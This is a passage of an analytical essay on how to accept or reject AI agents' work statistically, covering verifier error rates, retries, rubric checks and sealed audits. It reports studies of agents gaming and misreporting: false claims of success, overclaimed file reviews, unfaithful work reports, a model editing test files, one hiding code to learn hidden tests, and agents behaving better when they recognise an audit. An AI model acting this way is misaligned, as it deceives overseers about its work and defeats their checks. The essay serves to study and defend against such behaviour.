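Each new certification gives an unacceptable agent another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 certifications. In each one, the agent had a 70 per cent chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2 per cent. Otherwise, its failure rate was exactly 5 per cent. The simulation compared three rules for limiting the risk of certifying an unacceptable agent. The first rule used the same test every time, and the second halved the permitted risk with each test. The third, called α-investing, gave the supplier a total amount of permitted risk. Each test used up part of that amount, and some was restored each time the agent passed.

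| Rule | Sequences with at least one false certification | Acceptable agents certified |
|---|---|---|
| Same test every time | 23% | 94% |
| Halve the permitted risk each time | 1% | 21% |
| α-investing | 34% | 92% |

Halving the risk makes false certifications rare, but after about 15 rounds hardly any acceptable agent can pass. With α-investing, most acceptable agents still pass, and the rule guarantees a limit on the proportion of certifications that are false. Repeating the same test gives no such guarantee, but in this simulation it did slightly better on that proportion and on both measures in the table. The guarantee would matter more if most agents were unacceptable. When the unacceptable agents failed 8 per cent of the time instead of 5, false certifications were very rare under all three rules, so the choice of rule matters mainly for agents close to the limit. deVadoss treats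 that choice as a policy judgement and does not recommend a rule.

Utah's trial of AI prescribing has a time limit, and physicians review its decisions less closely as the number of patients grows. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla Health to offer the service for twelve months, with possible extensions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every acne prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

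If the physician found no errors in the first 100 cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate would be 3 per cent. After 500 cases without an error, it would be 0.6 per cent. Both bounds describe the system as it was when it handled those cases. If a later change raised the error rate to 5 per cent, a hypothetical weekly sample of 20 cases would contain no errors in 36 per cent of weeks.

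### When failures share a cause

Dodge and Romig require each lot to consist of pieces made under the same essential conditions. Göb and colleagues likewise assume a stable process in which one bad item does not make the next more likely. An agent's work can easily violate this assumption. If an agent converting the dates in 1,000 customer records takes 03/04 to mean 4 March when the customers meant 3 April, it will get every ambiguous date wrong for the same reason.

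Errors that share a cause are as likely to turn up in a random sample from a finished batch as the same number of unrelated errors. But the sample can mislead a buyer who uses it to judge other batches. Suppose the agent misunderstands one batch in twenty and gets everything in it wrong, but makes no other mistakes, so that 5 per cent of its work is bad overall. A buyer who reviews 59 items from a single batch will find no errors 95 per cent of the time and may conclude that the agent is reliable. If the buyer instead reviews one item from each of 59 batches, the chance of finding no errors falls to 4.8 per cent.

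Partial dependence has a smaller effect. If a sample contains *m* items from each batch, and the correlation between the results of two items in the same batch is ρ, it is worth about as much as a sample of independent items whose size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If results within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, 400 tasks from 20 equal batches give about as much information as 138 independent tasks. Successive samples of a building material can also be correlated, and Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, warn that ignoring this correlation can make the calculated chance of acceptance too optimistic.

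Errors can also spread when one piece of work relies on another. OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model in October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A random sample of 59 manuscripts would have had only a 23 per cent chance of including at least one of the three. A reviewer who finds a bad item should therefore look for its cause and check everything else the cause could affect, including items outside the sample.

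Changing the model partway through a batch also breaks the assumption that the process is stable. Suppose the old model produced the first half of a large batch without errors, and the new one produced the second half with 5 per cent bad work. A sample of 59 from the whole batch would pass 22 per cent of the time, because only about half of it comes from the new model. Dodge and Romig advise against combining material that is likely to differ in quality, so the buyer should sample each half separately.

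Under deVadoss's scheme, any change to the configuration requires a new certification. At 20 minutes per task, reviewing 400 tasks takes about 133 hours, which adds up to 1,600 hours a year if the agent changes every month. Some changes won't affect the failure rate, but the simulations cannot show which ones.

With the beta distribution that Göb and colleagues use, the buyer can include results from the old version but give them less weight. Suppose the old version failed on 8 of 400 tasks, and the buyer counts this as 2 failures in 100. If the new version then completes 41 tasks without a failure, the chance that its failure rate exceeds 5 per cent is below 2.5 per cent. The buyer has to choose how much weight to give the old results, and the calculation will be too optimistic if the new version is much worse than the old one.

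## Requirements with several parts, or parts nobody wrote down

Every calculation so far assumes that someone has specified what counts as good work. The search page had to answer a fixed set of queries, on a named server, in a mean time of at most 200 ms. In a real request, someone might write only "get search under 200 ms". That limit could apply to the average query or the slowest ones, and to the benchmark's queries or the ones customers type.

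Metrologists call the resulting doubt definitional uncertainty. It comes from an incomplete description of what is being measured, so a better instrument does not reduce it. In an invented example, a benchmark with almost no error gives three figures for one page. The mean is 185 ms for the fixed queries and 197 ms for last week's customer queries, but one customer query in twenty takes longer than 240 ms. The page passes if the limit applies to either mean and fails if it applies to the slow queries. More runs would only make the three figures more precise. Lowering the pass mark for the first figure to 190 ms would still let the page pass. A guard band of 55 ms would reject this page, but the gap between the mean and the slow queries differs from page to page, so no fixed width suits every page. The company has to decide which figure it meant.

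The industrial guides mostly assume that this problem doesn't arise. In the *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, written for chemists who test materials with several components, Kuselman, Pennecchi, da Silva and colleagues (2020) list negligible definitional uncertainty among their assumptions. They warn that this assumption can fail when a material is uneven or unstable. For example, a powder with more of an ingredient at the bottom of the drum has no single composition. Similarly, a web page that loads quickly at night and slowly at noon has no single speed.

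### Ten criteria, ten chances to be wrong

Splitting a vague request into separate criteria removes some of the doubt, but each one then needs its own verdict. JCGM 106 notes that conformity generally depends on several measured properties, but OIML's text gives procedures for only one property.

Suppose an item of work must meet ten criteria and passes the check on all of them. If each pass has an independent 2 per cent risk of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent. To reduce that to 2 per cent, the team would have to reduce the risk on each criterion to 0.2 per cent. False rejections accumulate too. If the check wrongly fails 3 per cent of good work on each criterion, it fails 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 per cent, of the work that meets all ten.

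The *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* calls the risk on one component a particular risk and the risk for the whole item a total risk. For an item drawn at random, let Pᵢ be the probability that component *i* passes its test, and Rᵢ the probability that it passes although its true value does not conform. When the components are independent, the guide's formula simplifies to

total consumer's risk = P₁P₂…Pₙ − (P₁ − R₁)(P₂ − R₂)…(Pₙ − Rₙ)

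One of the guide's examples is industrial alcohol, which is exempt from excise duty only if it contains enough of three additives that make it undrinkable. For a producer whose average doses are slightly above the legal minimum, the particular risks are 2.7, 3.4 and 4.6 per cent, and the total risk is 6.6 per cent of all batches. By the guide's figures, only 51 per cent of batches pass all three tests, so about 13 per cent of passing batches are short of at least one additive.

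The guide's claim that total risk grows with the number of components holds for its examples, which have at most four, but not in general. If every component has a P of 90 per cent and an R of 5 per cent, the total risk is 9 per cent for two components and 13 per cent for four. It peaks at 16 per cent for eight and falls to 8 per cent for twenty. With twenty components, only 12 per cent of items pass and about two thirds of those are bad, so the lower total risk is not an improvement. A team with a long checklist should therefore track the share of accepted work that is wrong.

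For a rejected item, the guide multiplies the risks of error for the components that failed. If an agent's work fails two criteria, and each failure has an independent 30 per cent chance of being a mistake, the chance that the work is good is at most 9 per cent. It is usually more useful to recheck work that failed only one criterion.

### When the errors are related

The 18 per cent figure assumes that the ten risks are independent, which is a strong assumption. The overall risk would be 2 per cent if the risks always affected the same items and 20 per cent if no two ever affected the same item, so 18 per cent is near the top of the range. For false rejections, the range is 3 to 30 per cent.

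The *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* warns that the effect of correlation is hard to predict. With agents, one reason is that faults in the work and errors in the check can both be correlated, with opposite effects. Suppose a judge overlooks one unmet criterion in ten. An agent that misunderstood the request may leave three criteria unmet. If the judge's errors are independent, it overlooks all three only once in a thousand, so the correlated faults make the bad work easier to catch. But if the judge misunderstands the request as the agent did, it may overlook all three, and the chance of a false acceptance goes back up to one in ten.

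Laboratories try to separate these two causes. Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advanced methods for assessment of risks of false decisions in analytical chemistry* that the true contents of a material may be correlated for natural reasons, as in an alloy of two metals, where more of one means less of the other. Correlation can also come from the equipment, for example when a worn column no longer separates two substances completely. They say that a laboratory must find the reason before it continues testing. A team could do the same with a judge by comparing its errors across criteria, as well as its verdicts. If the judge is too lenient about both the arithmetic and the layout of the same reports, it may be responding to some other feature of those reports, such as a confident summary.

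### Verdicts on 2,464 criteria

Long checklists are now a common way to grade agents on work that no test suite covers. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, measured how well AI verifiers apply them. They used one agent's attempt at each of 24 investment-banking tasks, of a kind that takes a banker five hours on average. Experts had written a rubric for each task, with 67 to 128 yes-or-no criteria about the resulting spreadsheets, slides and documents. Two practising bankers judged each of the 2,464 criteria separately, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The agent met about two thirds of the criteria.

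The bankers agreed on 92.1 per cent of the criteria. Some of their disagreements must have been oversights, but others may have come from wording that allowed two readings, another case of definitional uncertainty.

The researchers' own verifier, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the files and chooses what to inspect. The table gives its error rates with three models, calculated from the study's counts. F1 is a single score that combines the share of unmet criteria the verifier finds with the share of its objections that are right.

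| Model behind the verifier | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 6.8% | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 0.892 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.7% | 16.3% | 0.849 |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol have similar F1 scores, and the study could not establish a difference between them. But Gemini makes about as many false acceptances as false rejections, while GPT-6.1-Sol makes twelve times as many false rejections as false acceptances. Replacing Gemini with GPT-6.1-Sol avoids about 92 false acceptances and adds 155 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is at least 1.7 times as bad as a false rejection. For replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-6.1-Sol to be worthwhile, a false acceptance must be at least about 7.6 times as bad.

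A judge's instructions can also shift the balance between its two error rates. When Gandalf was given a page of banking conventions, it rejected criteria 2.2 percentage points more often, with no measurable change in F1. A team that edits its judge's instructions should remeasure both error rates, as it would after changing the model.

None of these verifiers is accurate enough for a rule that every criterion must pass. If errors were independent, a verifier with Gemini's false-rejection rate would fail half of all perfect work on a list of ten criteria, and almost all of it on a list of 100. The benchmark gives each criterion a weight and adds up the results, so a few wrong verdicts matter less, but tidy formatting can make up for a wrong valuation. A team could combine the two approaches, requiring a pass on a handful of critical criteria and using the total for the rest. This would work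 better if the critical criteria were ones the verifier judges well. Gandalf with Gemini was wrong on 4.8 per cent of criteria about whether a figure matched its source, but on 16.1 per cent of those about visual presentation.

The study used one attempt per task, made by either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5. Stronger agents would miss fewer criteria, and their faults might be subtler, so these error rates may not apply to their work.

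### The criterion missing from the list

Even a perfect verifier could accept bad work if the list of requirements left something out. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026), which concerns robots that measure parts, includes omissions in its calculation of risk. A false acceptance requires at least one of three errors: the system left out a requirement, matched a measurement to the wrong thing, or misjudged a requirement that it measured. The probability of a false acceptance is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these errors, whether or not they are independent.

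Suppose a checklist for an agent's task has ten criteria, each with a 2 per cent risk of being wrongly passed, and a 5 per cent chance of omitting something that matters. Ignoring mismatches, the total risk of false acceptance is at most 25 per cent. Perfect verdicts on all ten criteria would reduce that maximum only to 5 per cent. Stricter acceptance limits would not reduce the risk from an omission, because the omitted requirement is not measured.

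### The right result by the wrong route

Many checks inspect only the result and leave out how the agent got there. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a task that ends in the correct state although the agent broke a rule or misled the customer on the way. They studied three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with four attempts at each task. A judge, GPT-5, read the company's policy and the whole transcript of each attempt. It checked whether the agent

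- took only permitted actions,
- described the policy correctly,
- did what it said it had done,
- reported data accurately,
- respected the customer's wishes, and
- answered the customer's questions.

| Agent | Shop: successful | Shop: successful and clean | Airline: successful | Airline: successful and clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
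| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. On the shop's tasks, Mistral ranked above Kimi when only results counted, but below it when procedure counted too. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry out an action the customer had confirmed, then never did. Mistral made up flight details and miscalculated refunds.

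A gate with six conditions gives the judge six chances to raise a false alarm, so the researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes on the airline tasks by hand. They confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent, which suggests that false alarms explain little of the result. They reviewed only the cases the judge had flagged, so they could not tell how many violations it had missed, and the true shares may be higher.

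However, the word "corrupt" covers faults that differ greatly in seriousness. Of the violations in GPT-5's airline cases, 35 per cent were actions that broke the policy and 30 per cent were wrong statements about it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats all violations as equally serious, and suggest weighting them by risk. A company that did so would probably count fewer of these successes as false acceptances.

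The agents in this study had the policy in their instructions, so the rules they broke were stated requirements, but the benchmark's scoring did not test all of them. This gap is easier to close than one left by an unstated requirement, because someone can go through the policy and write a check for each rule.

### Damage that a rejection does not undo

The verifier tested by Zhang and colleagues rejected tasks after the agent had finished them. Rejection at that point does not reverse refunds the agent has already issued, whereas a factory can scrap a rejected part and a team can delete a rejected patch.

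The best decision depends on whether the refund has already been paid. Suppose, with invented figures, that paying a wrong refund costs a company 900, of which it can recover 100 if it notices the mistake afterwards. Stopping or reversing a correct refund costs it 100. Before the payment, the possible losses are the same as for the billing change, so the threshold for approving a refund is again 90 per cent. After the payment, rejecting a wrong refund saves only 100, so the threshold falls to 50 per cent. If a refund has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, the company should stop it before payment but leave it alone afterwards.

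Timing also affects the value of a review. Suppose a perfect review of that refund costs 30. Before the payment, the review saves 50 compared with refusing the refund outright. After the payment, it recovers only 20 on average, which is less than it costs.

An action that is hard to reverse therefore has to be checked before the agent takes it. But the reviewer then has less evidence, because they can see only a proposed action, such as a refund, and not the finished task. If a task involves 20 actions and a check wrongly stops 1 per cent of good actions, checking every action would also interrupt about 18 per cent of good tasks. If only two of those actions are irreversible, checking just those two would reduce that to about 2 per cent.

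Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading information, changing records and communicating. Reading and communicating may need checks as well as changes to records. Many changes to records can be reversed from a backup, but nobody can make a customer forget a message, and reading a private file can be a breach even if the agent does nothing else.

The company can also make more of the agent's work reversible. It can save emails as drafts, hold refunds for a day, or have the agent rehearse a database migration on a copy. This adds some delay, but it lets the company inspect the work and discard it if necessary before it takes effect.

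Sometimes the damage is to something unrelated to the task, such as another customer's order. Comparing all records before and after the task can reveal such damage even if nobody predicted it. However, Cao and colleagues found that some of τ-bench's comparisons penalised any change to the database, even when the agent had taken a legitimate alternative route. A comparison also misses anything it does not record. Archipelago, another verifier in the study by Dücker and colleagues, relies on comparing files. On a second set of tasks, where success often meant sending a message or making a booking, it marked about half of the criteria that had been met as unmet. Gandalf, which could query the applications themselves, made this error on 4 per cent.

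### Can requirements be made testable in advance?

An engineer might reply that all this is just poor specification. The customer can name the queries, the server and the statistic if "fast" is too vague, and list the rules if procedure matters. The banking rubrics are good evidence for this view. Experts turned open-ended assignments into about 100 criteria each, and two bankers working separately usually agreed on whether a criterion was met.

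The reply works well for tasks that recur. A company that processes thousands of refunds can justify the effort of writing down its rules, and it can add any unwritten rule that an agent breaks. A checklist built this way catches a fault from its second occurrence onwards. That is good enough for small refunds but not for a one-time database migration, where the first occurrence may be the only one that matters.

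A list of criteria is less useful for catching requirements that nobody wrote down. The bankers' agreement shows that the criteria were clear, but not that the list was complete. Once the Python library was found to read a generator twice, anyone could write "must work with generators", but the person who wrote the original task had not thought of it. Cao and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect breaches of norms that experts follow but find hard to put into words. Each added criterion also wrongly rejects some good work, so a list long enough to cover every conceivable fault would reject most of it.

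A team can at least estimate how often its lists of criteria are incomplete. For each of 60 finished tasks, it could ask an expert who has not seen the criteria to write down everything the result should satisfy. If three of the team's 60 lists lacked something important, the estimated omission rate would be 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper bound of about 12 per cent. The expert may forget the same things as the original author, so the real rate could be higher still. Where an omission would have serious consequences, the team can also ask a reviewer to say what is wrong with the result without using the checklist.

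## When the agent influences the evidence

An agent can influence the error in checks of its work, whereas industry's rules assume that a part, such as a resistor, cannot affect its own measurement error. The agent's developer may have trained it on the kind of check that the buyer uses. The agent may also resubmit work until the check accepts it, and it usually writes the report that a human reviewer reads first. An error rate that the team measured beforehand may then no longer apply.

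### Trying again until the check accepts

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks. It always gets half of them right, and the other half are beyond its ability, so every attempt at them is wrong. The hypothetical check from earlier sections accepts 95 per cent of correct work and 10 per cent of wrong work, and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next. Whenever the check rejects an item, the agent tries again.

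| Attempts allowed | Correct items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 499 | 95 | 16% |
| 3 | 500 | 136 | 21% |
| 5 | 500 | 205 | 29% |
| 10 | 500 | 326 | 39% |

As in the earlier example of a second attempt, the remaining tasks are the harder ones. After one round, 475 tasks are still open, and 450 of them are beyond the agent's ability. Work that passes on the second attempt therefore has a 35 per cent chance of being correct, and work that passes on the third has about a 3 per cent chance. A company that needs 90 per cent certainty, as with the billing change, could accept only work that passes on the first attempt.

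Retries don't cause this harm if the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every task. The share of accepted work that is wrong then stays at 9.5 per cent in each round, and the agent gets more work done. Real agents fall between these two cases because they solve some tasks on a second try and never solve others.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect with models that are now old. They generated 200 solutions to each short programming problem in a set, accepted the first that passed the ordinary tests, and checked it against a much larger set of tests. They counted a correct solution as a gain of 1 and tried several values, up to 8, for the loss from a wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten even when computing power was free, and for a weak model it could be zero. Solutions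 that passed the ordinary tests were also wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

The table assumes independent errors, but most errors in tests are systematic. If the check's 10 per cent false-acceptance rate comes from one hard task in ten whose tests never catch the fault, ten attempts let through the same 50 wrong items as one. But the agent's mistakes can vary between attempts. If the tests have a gap on 30 per cent of the hard tasks, and one wrong attempt in three falls into it, the false-acceptance rate on the first attempt is still 10 per cent. After ten attempts, the agent has found nearly all the gaps, and 23 per cent of the accepted work is wrong. Further attempts add almost nothing, because the tests for the other hard tasks have no gaps. Stroebl and colleagues similarly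 found that a subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect. An agent that reads the error messages may find a gap faster than one that guesses.

A decision rule for agents' work should therefore limit resubmissions. In the example, allowing only one attempt means rejecting 25 correct items, which a person could find by reviewing the rejected work. Allowing a second attempt recovers 24 of them but also accepts 45 more wrong items. The limit should apply to the task, because otherwise a new session or a second agent would restart the count.

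*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats rerunning a check on unchanged work as legitimate when the record shows that the work and the check were the same each time and only the environment differed, for example because a build server had failed. It also calls for recording every run, because stopping at the first pass favours lucky results, as it did with the slow search page.

### Tests that the agent wrote

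Agents often test their own work and cite the results when they hand it over. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 runs in which an agent finished its task but the code failed an independent evaluation. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna had to calculate how an elastic solid moves over time. In its own test, the agent set the allowed error larger than the movement it was meant to calculate, so a program that always answered zero would have passed. The submitted code passed this test but failed all six of the benchmark's tests.

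*FeatureArc* (2026) measures how informative an agent's own tests are. Agents extended a program in stages, and hidden tests checked each stage. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the work also passed the hidden tests only 52.7 per cent of the time. Among runs at the same stage of the same task, the work passed the hidden tests 52.9 per cent of the time if the agent's tests had passed and 47.9 per cent if they had failed. Some of the hidden tests may be too strict, but a reviewer who saw only the agent's test results would have learned very little from them.

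Agents' tests also tend to cover the newest work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests for the same project. Depending on the model, the final work passed the benchmark's tests for the last request in 84 to 94 per cent of chains. But in 29 to 55 per cent of those chains, it failed at least one test from an earlier request or from the original project.

### The agent's account of its work

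*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports how often an agent's last message claims a success that the records contradict. Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, where scoring depends on the final state of the customer's records or device, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failed runs' closing messages by typical phrases, such as "has been" or "I cannot", and a manual review of 200 messages agreed with 91.5 per cent of the labels.

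In the airline and retail tasks, about 47 per cent of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. Across all tasks, the share ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which tended to reason that an action should have worked without checking that it had. Someone deciding whether to believe an agent needs a different figure, the share of success claims that are false. In the airline and retail tasks, that share was about 12 per cent if every successful run also ended with a claim of success.

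Confident wording also misled models acting as judges. Advani asked five of them, using several prompts, whether the agent had completed the task. The best judge rated a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When two runs had both failed but only one agent admitted it, the judges rated the run with the admission as more likely to have failed 70 to 82 per cent of the time.

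Some of that preference is reasonable, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. A small experiment by Advani isolates the effect of wording better. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of agents that had admitted failure, making the messages confidently announce success but leaving the record of actions unchanged. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Hiding the closing message did not solve the problem, since no judge did better than 64 per cent without it. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

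An agent can also misstate how much work it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, in which agents are asked to review a set of files for tasks such as a security audit of a billing service or a final check of mathematical proofs. The files all fit within the models' context windows, and nothing prevents an agent from reading them all. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. They ran twelve models, most of them 100 times.

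In 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. It claimed a complete review in 52.8 per cent of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5 per cent, and admitted it in 19.6 per cent. The combined share of false claims and omissions ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. An agent's claim of a complete review was therefore very weak evidence that the review was complete. Even if the agent had made that claim in all 366 complete runs, 409 of the 775 claims would have been false.

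Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects, while agents that had covered every file missed 32 per cent. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 per cent, but their users knew that the review was unfinished. The researchers made the scenarios demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates probably overstate what happens on easier tasks.

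Reports from ordinary software work contain fewer false claims, but still many. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions in public code repositories and compared each claim with the agent's own records. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37 per cent. This figure doesn't measure how much of the work was bad, because a report can misdescribe good work. In one case from a related set that users had challenged, the agent reported 14 items on a to-do list instead of 10, although the new items themselves were fine.

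Other errors in that set would have led directly to a false acceptance. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch. In either case, a reviewer who asked for evidence would have received a real passing result that did not support the claim.

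*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,118 episodes in which developers had objected to something an agent did. In 22.6 per cent of them, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. This share grew over time, even as developers' objections became less common overall. The count excludes inaccurate reports that nobody noticed.

The agent's report matters even more where the surrounding software uses it to decide when to stop. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a telecom task in which a connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The agent declared the task done with a reading of 27.5, and the software ended the run. Reports can also understate progress. If a formatting problem is ignored, GPT-6 Astra named the right stage every time in the middle of a task, but only 48 per cent of the time after the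 task was complete, naming an earlier stage in the other cases. A team that waited for this agent to announce completion would sometimes have paid for unnecessary work.

### Training on a grader

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sometimes passes wrong work, training can reinforce whatever behaviour led the grader to pass it.

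Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model comes to follow its grader when the grader rewards something other than what the model's developers want. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

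| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The same tendency also grew, on average, across 14 coding evaluations in which only style was at stake, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. This evidence comes from a single training run of one model, before any safety training, and relies on beliefs that the researchers had implanted. A second result, from an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with rewards for passing unit tests, also supports the finding. That model had learned to edit the test files, and on one of the style choices it followed the grader far more than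 the original model did.

The result from Højmark and colleagues gives a reason to distrust a false-acceptance rate measured before a round of training, although they did not measure how often any check passes wrong work. Suppose a check always catches one kind of fault, always misses another, and accepts 95 per cent of correct work. Training penalises only the faults that the check catches. The table shows invented figures for 100 items of work before training and two possible results afterwards.

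| | Before training | After training: agent corrects faults | After training: agent also hides some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 50 | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong items that the check catches | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong items that the check misses | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| False-acceptance rate of the check | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| Pass rate | 52.5% | 90.5% | 91% |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 9.5% | 5.5% | 16.5% |

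In the middle column, the agent has improved without gaming the check. The check's false-acceptance rate still rises fivefold, because most of the remaining faults are ones it can't detect. In the last column, the agent has also learned to hide some faults that the check would have caught, for example by writing code that works only for the values in the tests. The pass rate is almost the same in both columns, so a team that still assumed a false-acceptance rate of 10 per cent when correcting it would conclude in both cases that about 95 per cent of the work was correct.

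The problem can arise even when the buyer's check differs from the one the developer used in training, as long as both miss the same faults. This seems likely when both consist of unit tests or of similar models acting as judges. The problem shrinks as the grader improves. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so a model that follows its grader closely may behave well if the grader rewards the right things.

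### Evidence that the agent doesn't control

The simplest remedy is to check the result itself rather than rely on the agent's account of it. Someone can query the payment system to confirm a refund, or check which version is running after a deployment. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, where the simulated customer could also check the state, only 3 per cent of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. Advani treats the link between the customer's access and the low rate of false claims as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain with such access, it had 15 false successes, and it differed from the other domains in other ways.

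A review leaves no such result to inspect, but the software around the agent can record which files it opened. Smyth and colleagues detected the false claims this way, and a team could require such a log with every review. The log shows what the agent read, but not how well it understood the contents.

A model can also compare the report with the agent's records. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a list of typical discrepancies to look for, it found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and about 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a general request to find such claims, it found 60 per cent. Yang and colleagues warn that agents might learn to evade a detector like this if developers used it in training.

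The agent never sees a held-back check and cannot retry against it. In the first example, ten attempts left 326 wrong items among the 826 accepted. Suppose the team then runs a held-back check once on all 826, with the same error rates as the first check but independent errors. It would pass 475 correct items and about 33 wrong ones, so the share of accepted work that is wrong would fall from 39 per cent to 6.4 per cent.

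That protection lasts only as long as the agent doesn't learn the second check's verdicts. If the agent may retry until it passes both checks, the share of accepted work that is wrong rises back to 39 per cent after a hundred attempts. The agent must also have no access to the tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

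### Sealed audits

An agent that recognises a test may take more care during the test than in ordinary work. deVadoss, whose scheme for certifying a failure rate appears in an earlier section, describes what this does to an audit. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate in ordinary use, *d* the chance that it recognises an audit task, and ε the proportion by which its failure rate falls when it does. Then

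failure rate in the audit = p(1 − dε)

An agent with a true failure rate of 6 per cent should not pass an audit when the limit is 5 per cent. But if it always recognises the audit and then fails 60 per cent less often, it will fail on only 2.4 per cent of the audit's tasks.

The proposed remedy draws the audit from real work:

1. Before the work begins, the auditor chooses at random which of the coming tasks to audit.
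2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the list without revealing it.
3. The agent carries out all the tasks as usual.
4. An independent reviewer judges the chosen tasks, and the auditor reveals the list so that anyone can confirm it has not changed.

Since the agent can't tell which tasks are on the list, it fails on them at the same rate as on the rest. The commitment also stops the auditor from choosing convenient tasks after seeing the results. deVadoss calculated the chance of a false certification in the 400-task test described earlier.

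| True failure rate | Agent recognises half the audit tasks | Agent recognises all of them | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 8% | 0.5% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 12% | under 0.01% |

These are calculations, not observations of real agents, and the 60 per cent improvement is an assumption. A smaller improvement would do less damage. If the agent always recognised the audit but failed only 20 per cent less often during it, its apparent failure rate would be 4.8 per cent, and it would rarely pass.

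Sealing the list also doesn't stop the agent's report from misleading the reviewer. If the agent's confident reports of success cause the reviewer to overlook half of all failures, an agent that fails 6 per cent of tasks appears to fail only 3 per cent, and it passes the sealed audit about 46 per cent of the time. deVadoss acknowledges that the method depends on independent judgement, which has to happen where the agent cannot observe it. The audited tasks are also real, so the audit can't replace a check before an irreversible action.

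### Human suppliers also game inspections

A manufacturer might reply that none of this is new. Suppliers have long sent their best parts for inspection, and some products have behaved differently when tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Researchers had found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The European Union's approval procedure now includes road tests, which, like a sealed audit, measure the product in ordinary use.

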